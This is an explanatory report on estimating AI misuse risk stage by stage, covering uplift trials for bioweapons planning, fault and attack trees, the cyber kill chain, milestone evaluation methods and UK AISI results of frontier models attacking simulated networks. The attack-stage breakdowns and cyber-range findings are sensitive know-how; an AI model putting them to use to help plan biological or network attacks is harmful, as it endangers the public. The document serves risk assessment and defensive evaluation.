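# Estimating AI misuse risk stage by stage, and forecasting when it becomes serious

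## Why misuse risk is assessed stage by stage

Misuse risk is the risk that a person or group will deliberately use an AI model to cause serious harm. The standard examples are biological attacks and intrusions into computer networks. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), such as Claude or ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Their developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they watch for and the precautions they will take. Every framework that a leading developer had released by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

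A model's correct answer to a dangerous question is weak evidence of danger, because the information may already be a web search away. In that case, the model has added little except convenience. Convenience can matter. Anthropic, which develops Claude, points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help someone whose procedure has just gone wrong. How much this matters depends on how well people would do with only a search engine, and evaluators can't learn that from the model's answer.

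An attack is also a long project, and a single answer from a model helps with only a small part of it. Suppose a project has ten stages, and a person has an 80% chance of completing each one they reach. Their chance of completing all ten is about 11%. A model that makes one of those stages certain raises this only to about 13%. Now suppose one stage is much harder than the rest, with a 5% chance of success, and the model raises that to 50%. The chance of finishing the project rises tenfold, from about 0.7% to 6.7%. The value of good advice therefore depends heavily on which stage it helps with, and an assessor can't judge that without dividing the project into stages.

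### The basic terms and a harmless example

An assessor starts by assuming a threat actor, which is a person or group with a given level of skill, budget, amount of time and motive. A threat model describes more fully who attempts what harm, by which route and with which resources. A lone biology student and a state laboratory need different threat models, because advice that would greatly improve the student's chances of causing harm may be routine knowledge in the laboratory.

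A stage is a part of the project that must succeed for the whole project to succeed, and end-to-end success means completing every stage. The baseline is how well the same actor would do with their other tools but without the AI model. Uplift is the increase over that baseline in the chance of success, or in the speed or quality of the work, that comes from using the model.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) illustrates uplift with a harmless task. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch beach balls. One team could consult Claude, while the other had only the internet and served as the baseline. The Claude team completed more of the tasks and took about half as long over them, which is uplift in both quantity and speed. Only the Claude team made substantial progress towards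 end-to-end success, which would have been a robot that found and retrieved a ball entirely by itself.

Anthropic added a revealing detail in a follow-up of June 2026. Before the experiment, staff had checked whether the model, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks with no human involved. It could not. It got stuck on the preliminary job of connecting to the robot, as the team without Claude also did. Yet a team of people working with that same model went well beyond what the other team managed. A model that fails a task alone may still help a person through it, so a test of the model by itself can understate uplift. (Eight employees in two teams amount to a single comparison, so the size of the effect deserves little weight.)

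### Capability, uplift and risk

In public debate about AI and weapons, people often conflate capability, uplift and risk, which require different evidence. Capability is what a model can get right, uplift is what a given person can do with its help, and risk is how much harm to expect as a result.

Capability is the easiest to measure because testing it requires no human participants. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio uses one such benchmark to test how well models troubleshoot laboratory work in virology. Anthropic reports that, within a year, Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts on it to scoring comfortably above them. The comparison was demanding because the experts answered questions in their own specialities, but it covered only answers to questions, not practical laboratory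 work.

Measuring uplift requires human participants. Anthropic ran several trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical bioweapons project. Some had only basic internet resources. Others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, to show the most the model could contribute. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. A similarly designed experiment in 2023, with earlier models, found no statistically significant difference.

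Carrying out a plan in a laboratory takes access to materials, persistence over months of setbacks, and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or watching. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small pilot in a real laboratory, with eight participants and basic, harmless protocols, and saw no evidence of uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company reads this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people suppose. If so, a model has little to add where novices already succeed with a search engine, but novices can also do more without a model than assessors had assumed. The pilot was too small and its protocols too simple to settle the matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a much larger randomised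 trial, designed because benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill or whether a novice can draw out a model's expertise and apply it over a long task.

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not be enough to determine risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, criticises developers' safety frameworks for setting thresholds on what models can do without measuring the resulting danger. It defines risk as the product of how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence is completed, and the size of the harm if it is. Suppose that a model raises an actor's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The same uplift leads to one additional success every ten years on average if there are ten attempts a year, but only one every two thousand years if there is one attempt every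 twenty years.

A model can also change the other terms of the product. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper on network attacks, uses "uplift" to cover a higher probability that an attack succeeds ("efficacy uplift"), a larger number of attacks ("volume uplift") and the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims ("target uplift"). A trial that measures only whether participants finish a task can provide evidence about efficacy uplift, but not about the other two.

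Civil aviation has a threshold for risk rather than capability. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator can compare an estimate with that figure and judge whether the risk is acceptable. Knowing that a model has outscored virologists doesn't provide a comparable figure. Anthropic said it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific education. That is a cautious claim about the middle question, and it includes no estimate of how many people would try or with what result.

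### Where the method comes from

Engineers have long had to estimate the probability of events that have rarely or never happened, and most of the methods AI assessors use come from engineering. The oldest is the fault tree, which Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived in 1962, according to Boeing, which then applied it to the Minuteman, an intercontinental ballistic missile. An analyst starts with an event that must not occur and works backwards, asking at each step what would have been enough to cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes the two basic connections, or gates. At an AND gate, all the causes below must be present, as when a hospital loses power only if both the mains supply and the generator fail. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so a lamp goes out if its bulb dies or a fuse blows. For the Minuteman,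 analysts drew separate trees for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and faulty launch, and found that these three gave a complete overview of a very complex system.

Risk assessment got its habit of looking for the few dominant causes from fault trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a tree contribute significantly to the probability of the event at the top, and that the importance of basic events can differ by orders of magnitude. For misuse, the event at the top is the attacker's success, and analysts look for the stages where help would change the outcome most. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that a fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst judges realistic. Misuse estimates have the same limit, because they leave out any attack route that nobody thought of.

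Event trees run in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from a first event, such as a broken pipe in a nuclear reactor, and follows what happens next depending on whether each safety system works or fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used them together with fault trees in a large study of reactor accidents. Its *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) explains that it did so because reactors had not been operating long enough for anyone to estimate the risk of improbable accidents from the record alone. Each probability along a branch is conditional, meaning the chance of that event given everything that has already happened on the branch. The 80% in the ten-stage example above was a conditional probability.

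The reactor study is also the method's best-known embarrassment. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock, officials hoped to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, and the study's executive summary presented very low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified. A review committee praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for ignoring uncertainty. The commission accepted the committee's findings and told its staff to use such techniques with caution. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Dividing accidents into sequences had therefore pointed engineers to the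 right weaknesses, even though the final numbers were shaky. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) codified the tree-building technique in the regulator's *Fault Tree Handbook*, partly because the same review committee had recommended using it more widely.

Attack trees account for the fact that attackers, unlike pipes and valves, choose where to attack. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches, again using AND for steps that are all necessary and OR for alternatives. Its main example is a safe, which a thief might open by picking the lock, cutting through the metal or learning the combination. If each step has a cost, steps joined by AND cost the sum of their individual costs, and a set of alternatives costs as much as the cheapest one.

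Because attackers can choose the cheapest alternative, making one attack more expensive helps a defender only until another becomes the cheapest. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. The safe's owner pays that person better, which raises the price of a bribe to $80,000. But the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire people to make threats for that amount. A threat model also has to name its actor. Schneier insists that an attack tree means little without knowledge of the attacker, because skill, money, access and willingness to go to prison determine which attacks are feasible.

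The most recent of these predecessors is the cyber kill chain, a list of the phases of a network intrusion that analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted from military targeting doctrine. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) argue that an intruder must get through every phase, so a defender can stop an attempt by blocking any one of them. The idea that a harmful project is a chain that can be broken at many points comes from this work. On its own, the idea makes defence look easier than it is, because attackers can change methods, as Schneier's thief did when one route became expensive. Hutchins and colleagues recognise that intruders try again and adapt, but they argue that adapting costs money, so intruders reuse tools, and each reuse gives the defender another chance to catch them. A chain is best treated as one path through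 an attack tree. How much blocking it lowers the total risk depends on what other paths the same actor could take.

### From stages to a forecast

Applied to AI, this method has five steps. Assessors first divide the harmful project into stages. They then estimate the chance of success at each stage with and without the model, using tests of the model, trials with human participants or, where neither exists, the judgement of specialists. Next, they combine these estimates into a chance of end-to-end success. They convert that chance into expected harm using the number of attempts and the damage each success would do. Finally, they extend the estimates from existing models to those that developers are likely to release next.

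Murray and colleagues, for example, choose scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a type of attack. They break each scenario into parameters and first estimate every parameter for an attacker who makes negligible or no use of AI. They then ask specialists how each parameter would change if an LLM could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The answers link benchmark scores to risk, so the estimate can be updated for a new model using its score, without interviewing the specialists again. They concede that there is little data on harm from AI to check the results against. Each step also depends on the one before, so a missing stage or a mistaken baseline at the start will distort the combined probability, the estimate of harm and the forecast.

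## Dividing a harmful project into stages

The stages of an attack depend on the scenario, so assessors first choose the actor, the target and the type of attack. Murray and colleagues take all three from existing classifications where they can, so that others can repeat the assessment. For network attacks, they take actors from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They take targets from official lists of critical infrastructure, such as health care and financial services.

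These lists allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour kinds of attack that have been common in the past. They also look for scenarios in which an LLM would supply a missing skill, let attackers do much more of the same thing, or make a new kind of attack possible, which a selection based only on past attacks would miss. In their companion paper on network attacks, they ended up with nine models. Adding up the risk from only the selected scenarios gives too low a total unless the assessors correct for the harm from those they dropped.

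### Published lists of stages

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides a biological attack into five stages: ideation (settling on a plan), acquisition (obtaining a biological agent), magnification (producing more of it), formulation (putting it into a usable form) and release. For OpenAI's trial, specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one research task for each stage. A hundred participants attempted all five tasks, and those with GPT-4 did at most slightly better than those with only the internet. Separate tasks let the specialists write marking schemes with correct answers, which would have been hard for an open-ended exercise, and let OpenAI see at which stages the model helped.

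*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) divides the same kind of project differently. Its chain starts earlier, with a malicious intention, and includes testing the agent before its release. OpenAI did not need an intention stage because it wanted to know how well people could answer questions about the later work. An estimate of the total risk does need to account for intention, because nobody makes an attempt without it.

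The standard list for network attacks is Lockheed Martin's seven-stage kill chain. The intruder studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious software (weaponisation), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses a weakness to run it (exploitation). The intruder then secures lasting access (installation), communicates with the software from outside (command and control) and finally steals, spies or destroys (actions on objectives).

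MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of how real attackers have behaved, is instead a matrix of tactics and techniques, as Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. A tactic is a goal, such as gaining initial access to a network, and a technique is a specific method of reaching it. Assessors can use the kill chain to see the order of events in an attack and ATT&CK to see how many ways there are to get through each part.

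### Necessary stages and alternative routes

A stage list needs to distinguish the steps an attacker must complete from those that are alternatives to each other. A fault tree joins required steps with AND gates and alternatives with OR gates, and confusing the two distorts the total risk estimate.

Suppose an intruder has to get into a locked building before doing anything else. The assessor puts the chance of getting through the door at 10% but overlooks a window, which offers a 20% chance. An intruder who takes the better route gets in 20% of the time, and one who can try both gets in 28% of the time, if failure at one doesn't affect the other. The assessor's figure for this stage is therefore too low by a factor of two or nearly three, and so is the figure for the whole project, even if the other stages are estimated well. The estimate of uplift may be even further off, because an assessor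 who has listed only the door will find no uplift from an AI model that helps only with the window.

Omitting a necessary stage makes the total risk estimate too high. Including one that is merely useful makes it too low, because the calculation then treats some attackers as failing when they would have succeeded without that stage. Murray and colleagues leave out such "nice to haves". They also leave out any stage that could fail only for a reason already covered by an earlier one, since counting the same failure twice also lowers the estimate.

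Even a complete list of alternatives can mislead if the assessor treats the attacker's choice among them as a matter of chance. The US Department of Homeland Security did this in 2006, in a computer-based assessment of bioterrorism covering 28 biological agents. Specialists supplied a probability for each decision a terrorist might make, including which agent to use. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, part of a review the department had commissioned, argued that attackers' choices should instead be a result of the analysis, worked out from what would best serve the attackers' aims. The reviewers pointed out that, under the department's method, the probability of terrorists choosing an agent would stay the same even if a discovery completely changed how effective it was.

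The same mistake would be serious in an assessment of AI. Suppose nine in ten attackers take a route with a 20% chance of success and the rest take one with a 2% chance, so about 18% succeed overall. A new model then raises the chance of success on the less popular route to 60%. An assessor who keeps the old nine-to-one split will raise the overall estimate only to 24%. But attackers who notice the change will switch to the easier route and have a 60% chance of success. Historical data on which methods attackers prefer may therefore be least reliable when a model has made an unpopular method much easier.

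### How finely to divide

The 2006 assessment also shows the danger of too much detail. It divided an attack into 17 stages, most of them with several possible outcomes. Each agent required 5,448 distinct probabilities, which in theory combined into as many as 350 million paths. Specialists, most of them from a single research institute, had to supply these probabilities. In its full review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council criticized models "with fidelity far exceeding existing data".

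The reviewers advised the Department of Homeland Security to remove two stages and merge others, keeping only those it needed to calculate probabilities and consequences realistically. They considered five consecutive stages a somewhat artificial classification of one technical effort. But they acknowledged that the finer division might be useful to intelligence agencies, which can sometimes link a narrow stage to a specific capability they have seen a group acquire. The department replied that it would adopt every "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendation in later editions.

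Stages can also be too coarse. Nobody can write a test for "carries out a biological attack", and a specialist who has to put one number on it must weigh many considerations. Murray and colleagues argue that narrower stages are easier to estimate, correspond better to benchmarks (which usually test narrow abilities), and show which part of the project accounts for most of the risk or the uncertainty. Coarse stages can also hide uplift, because a specialist who sees only the broad heading may not change the estimate when a model makes one part of the stage much easier.

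Dividing a project more finely has drawbacks beyond the extra work. An expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they do, which covers methods nobody has written down. If the expert has to estimate particular steps instead, they can consider only the methods on the list. Two experts may also picture different methods when they estimate the same narrow step, so their combined figures can describe an attack that neither had in mind. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing once an expert can estimate each stage and the stages capture every way AI might help. They also stop where good data exist on how often a stage succeeds but not on how it succeeds, because splitting it would replace data with guesses.

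Dividing the same project into different stages can change its estimated chance of success, even when one person supplies every number. In a hypothetical example, an assessor divides a project into four stages, and a specialist gives each a 50% chance of success, for an overall chance of about 6%. The assessor then splits every stage into three and asks again. To be consistent, the specialist would have to give each of the twelve smaller stages about a 79% chance, but few people can judge a small technical step that precisely. An answer of 70% for each stage would lower the overall chance to 1.4%, and an answer of 90% would raise it to 28%.

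With twelve stages, making every estimate about ten percentage points too low or too high moves the answer across a twentyfold range. With four stages, the same error (40% or 60% instead of 50%) moves it across a fivefold range, from 2.6% to 13%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, but there is some reason to expect mostly underestimates. Someone considering the ninth stage in isolation may picture an average beginner, although anyone who has completed eight stages is probably much better than average. A simple check is to ask the same specialist for the coarse estimates as well. A large gap between the two totals shows that the way the project was divided is affecting the result.

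### Finding the bottlenecks

Some stages deserve more attention than others, and Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a way to decide which to test. They started from more than 12,000 instances, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group, in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks. Many of these were only requests for help with a small part of an attack, such as looking up a target organisation's staff or improving a script.

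Rodriguez and colleagues selected seven types of attack, which they call archetypes, from these and other incident records. The archetypes include phishing, which uses deceptive messages, and denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic. The researchers compare the set to the basket of goods used to measure inflation. Assessors could re-estimate the cost of the same attacks as models improve to see whether attacking is becoming cheaper. But the researchers chose the archetypes partly because AI seemed likely to help with them, so a fall in the basket's cost would probably exaggerate AI's effect on cyberattacks as a whole.

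To find out which stages take the most effort, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google to assess thirteen very damaging historical attacks. As a baseline, the experts estimated how many days of work, and how much other spending, a typical Google security expert would need to reproduce each stage without AI tools. Two experts reviewed each of seven attacks, one expert reviewed each of the other six, and colleagues then commented on the estimates. The researchers valued labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that took at least 10% of the total resources.

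| Stage | Attacks (of 13) in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The preparatory stages of weaponisation and reconnaissance account for more than half of the resources on average. However, Rodriguez and colleagues observe that evaluators have concentrated on whether models can exploit vulnerabilities and have paid less attention to reconnaissance and avoiding detection.

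The figures are fragile, though. The average cost of actions on objectives was $525,000, but it falls to $16,500 if one attack is excluded, the 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds. The 10% rule also depends on how finely the assessor divides the project. If weaponisation were split into four equal parts, each would take about 9% of the resources, and the largest bottleneck in the table would disappear even though the work would be just as hard.

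### Cost or probability

Rodriguez and colleagues chose cost because they think the main danger is that AI will make expensive stages cheap, allowing attacks that only well-funded groups could previously afford. They propose measuring how long a task takes, how reliably a model completes it, how much expertise the user still needs and how easily the user can repeat it against other targets. But in the test they report, they recorded the share of 50 hacking exercises that a model solved, which is closer to a probability than to a cost.

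Murray and colleagues also look for bottlenecks, but they mainly estimate each stage's likelihood of success rather than its cost, because they suspect likelihood applies more universally across different kinds of risk. A stage that is cheap to attempt but usually fails is a bottleneck by probability, though it may add little to the total cost. Because the total is the sum of the stages' costs, a model that did all the weaponisation for free would reduce the cost of an average attack in the table by only about 36%. The stages' probabilities are multiplied together, so improving one weak stage can have a much larger effect, as in the earlier ten-stage example, where it raised the chance of success tenfold.

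If an attacker can keep trying, an assessor can convert the chance of success into an expected cost. An attempt that costs $1,000 and works one time in fifty costs $50,000 per success, on average. This is a sensible way to describe difficulty for a professional team with salaries to pay and months to spare. It suits a novice less well, because someone who doesn't understand why an attempt failed may fail the same way every time. A failed attempt may also use up scarce materials or attract the police.

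The DeepMind survey is also limited as a guide to probability because its experts estimated the cost of attacks that had taken place. Their answers show what it takes to repeat a known attack, but not how many similar attempts failed or at which stage. Biological attacks are rare, so there are also few past cases whose cost experts could estimate. Probability therefore seems the better measure for biological attacks, even though assessors will have to rely heavily on judgement to estimate it.

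### The case for analysing the whole chain

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published evidence on AI and biological risk and made the best-known case for looking beyond any single stage. Most studies of LLMs had tested whether a model helped people find information and plan. Peppin and colleagues objected that this is usually only an early part of the project. Harm occurs only after someone makes and releases a dangerous biological agent, so better information might still leave the chance of an attack low. They knew of no empirical study that connected help with information to success at the later stages, and they recommended "whole-chain risk analysis" to fill the gap. In the published version, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), they added that assessors should draw on experts in biology and risk management.

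OpenAI had reached a similar view from its own trial. It found that dangerous biological information was already easier to find online than it had expected. Since bioterrorism has nevertheless been rare, it inferred that laboratory access or expertise was more likely to be the bottleneck. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because attacks would also be rare if very few people wanted to carry one out.

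The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) supports the argument for one class of AI. It concludes that physically producing a biological weapon remains a bottleneck, and that AI models for biological design don't affect it. The committee studied specialised tools that work with biological data and excluded general chatbots. A chatbot could still affect production by helping a user work out why an experiment failed. The committee also thought that automated laboratories might eventually ease the bottleneck.

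The evidence that Peppin and colleagues reviewed predates the Claude 4 planning trials and the large hands-on trial described earlier. Their reasoning about the chain still holds, but people can draw too much comfort from it. If a model raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 10% to 50%, and the later stages together have a 2% chance of success, the total rises from 0.2% to 1%. The difficult later stages keep the total small, but they don't reduce the fivefold uplift. They would reduce it only if people who planned successfully with the model's help were less likely than other successful planners to complete the rest. Whole-chain analysis is therefore a good reason not to treat a strong planning score as a forecast of attacks, but it doesn't justify ignoring the score.

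### When the stage list is secret

Anyone can inspect the kill chain and ATT&CK for network attacks, because defenders use them daily. Biological assessments are less open. OpenAI named its five stages but withheld the full list of tasks and the marking scheme, since a detailed account of what an attacker must get right could help one. It also based each task on a different process and biological agent, so that no participant would learn how to complete any one project.

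These precautions are sensible, but they limit what readers can conclude from the results. Outsiders can't check whether the list misses an alternative route, or whether one task fairly represents a whole stage. OpenAI said it could not be sure that its questions captured every aspect of each stage. Because the five tasks belong to different projects, nobody can combine the scores into an estimate of the chance of completing any one project. Comparing developers is also difficult, because two companies might both report results for "acquisition" after setting tasks of quite different difficulty.

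Developers can show the details to vetted reviewers, but that works only if the reviewers can follow the calculation from start to finish. The committee that examined the 2006 bioterrorism assessment received briefings from the analysts but still could not work out the actual risk of any agent, because the department had divided all its results by a number it did not disclose. The committee could see only how the agents ranked against one another.

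## Testing an AI model on each stage

Once assessors have listed the stages, they need to estimate the chance of success at each. If a stage is done on a computer, they can have the model attempt it without a human user. A language model only produces text, so assessors connect it to a program called scaffolding, which runs the model's commands, returns the results and prompts the model for the next command. The model and scaffolding together are called an agent.

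A stage score is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the stage, given a starting point, a set of tools and a limit on compute. It measures what the agent can do alone rather than uplift, which is how much it helps people. The two can differ. In Project Fetch, the model got stuck when working alone but still helped people.

Running the whole project many times and counting the successes is a poor test when success is rare. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators need 1,000 runs, on average, to see one success. They can't ignore such a small chance, because the harm from one success could be enormous.

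### The milestone method

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways around this problem. The main one, the milestone method, replaces one rare event with several events that are each more common.

Evaluators first choose checkpoints that mark partial progress through the task and put them in order. For each checkpoint, they prepare the computer as if the agent had already passed all the earlier ones, using either a solution written by a person or the record of a run in which the model got that far. They start the agent from each prepared state several times and count how often it reaches the next checkpoint. Finally, they multiply the success rates:

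P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the conditional probability of passing the second milestone after passing the first. Suppose an agent attempts each of a task's four milestones ten times and succeeds 3, 5, 2 and 4 times. Its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 1.2%. At that rate, 40 attempts at the whole task would have a 62% chance of producing no successes, whereas the 40 shorter runs produced a usable estimate.

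Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that using milestones also makes the estimate steadier. For a task with a 1% chance of success that divides into two milestones with a 10% chance each, the typical error is about 0.4 percentage points with 100 runs at each milestone, compared with about 0.7 with 200 runs of the complete task. Evaluators can also use milestones to see where the agent gets stuck.

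The method assumes that an agent starting from a prepared state does about as well as one that got there by itself. A person's solution may leave the files tidier than the agent would have, which makes the next milestone easier. But an agent that has worked through the earlier milestones may have learned something useful. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call a version of this the "transport assumption" and point out that the test doesn't check it. They also show that a record of zero successes is weaker evidence about many attempts if an attacker can keep the progress from failed attempts.

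### Counting an expert's help in bits

If the agent fails every attempt at even one milestone, the product is zero, however close the agent came to passing. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed a companion method, expert best-of-N, which measures how much help the agent would have needed.

At each step, the model proposes N possible next actions instead of one. The evaluators sort them from most to least probable according to the model, and an expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received.

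The method measures this help in bits of information. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and specifying an outcome of probability p takes −log₂(p) bits. The method assumes that the model would have taken the option at position i by itself with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1 if the list is endless. Choosing option i therefore counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first option, about 2.6 for the second and about 3.6 for the third.

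Evaluators convert the total number of bits back into a chance of success by raising 2 to the power of minus that number. Suppose an expert guides an agent through three steps, choosing the first option twice and then the third. The help adds up to about 5.6 bits, so the chance of success is 2^−5.6, or about 2%. Multiplying the probabilities of the three choices, 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, gives the same answer, 1 in 48.

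### Comparing both methods with observed success

Højmark and colleagues checked the methods on ten harmless tasks that agents could complete often enough for their successes to be counted directly. The tasks involved programming, logic and arithmetic, and had between two and eight milestones. The models were GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. For each task, the researchers made 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone. They also made three runs with an expert, who had 16 options at each step.

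They judged the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run counted only if the agent gave the correct answer at every milestone, in order, as well as at the end. The milestone method did well by this standard, and the observed success rate fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval for only one task in ten. Under the more realistic rule, only the final answer mattered. The milestone estimates were then too low for all ten tasks, and for seven of them the observed rate fell outside the interval. Five of the tasks show the range of errors:

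| Task | Observed success (final answer only) | Milestone estimate | Best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it, then change it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of a gas | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

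The good result under the strict rule suggests that multiplying the conditional probabilities was sound. The error arose because agents found other routes to the right answer, which the method doesn't count. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, so they expect larger errors on complicated projects. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can sensibly start in several places.

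A more basic flaw of best-of-N is that it counts each expert choice as at least one bit of information, even when nearly every option would work, so each step at least halves the estimate. If an agent doubles a number eight times and the expert accepts its first suggestion every time, the estimated success rate is 1 in 256, or 0.4%. That matches the estimate in the table, although the agent succeeded 96% of the time.

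A different conversion from bits to probability wouldn't solve this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting. Each step raises the number of bits needed without making the task noticeably harder. Eventually the easy task needs as many bits as a hard one, and no formula can convert the same number of bits into two different chances of success.

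Both methods therefore tended to underestimate what models could do, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. It is less clear how large the error would be for truly rare successes, because the methods were meant for tasks that agents almost never complete, and nine of the ten tasks had observed success rates of at least 25%. On the one hard task, the milestone estimate was thirty times too low, but the observed rate was based on only three successes.

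Højmark and colleagues recommended using better methods from the statistics of rare events. Measuring rare successes has since become less of a problem for network attacks, because the best models now complete some long simulations often enough for testers to count the successes.

### A simulated attack from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a planned 32-step attack that ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's published tests, the agent starts at the first step and continues until it finishes or uses up its computing budget. AISI records how far the agent got, using milestones, but doesn't start it from prepared later stages or multiply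 results across stages.

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it in eighteen months. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in full, succeeding in three of its ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

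AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a later version of the same model had finished six runs out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished three. In July results from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, the two best models finished six and seven runs out of ten, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished one (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 was due for release as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run privately.

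| Model | Results reported in 2026 | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but it finished only three of its ten runs. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven stopped after about 18 on average. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but only Kimi K3 ever completed all 32 steps.

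Scores for partial progress can mislead in the same way on a single stage. UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not reach the most serious level for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached that level for an average of 20 flaws.

In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish three runs in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six in ten. This helps explain why Mythos Preview could solve 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which test separate skills, and still fail most of its early runs on the range.

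Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. Three completions are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six are compatible with about 26% to 88%, so the improvement between April and May could partly be luck. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

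Cooling Tower also shows that, without prepared starts, a test provides no evidence about stages the agent never reaches. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. When the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed, AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

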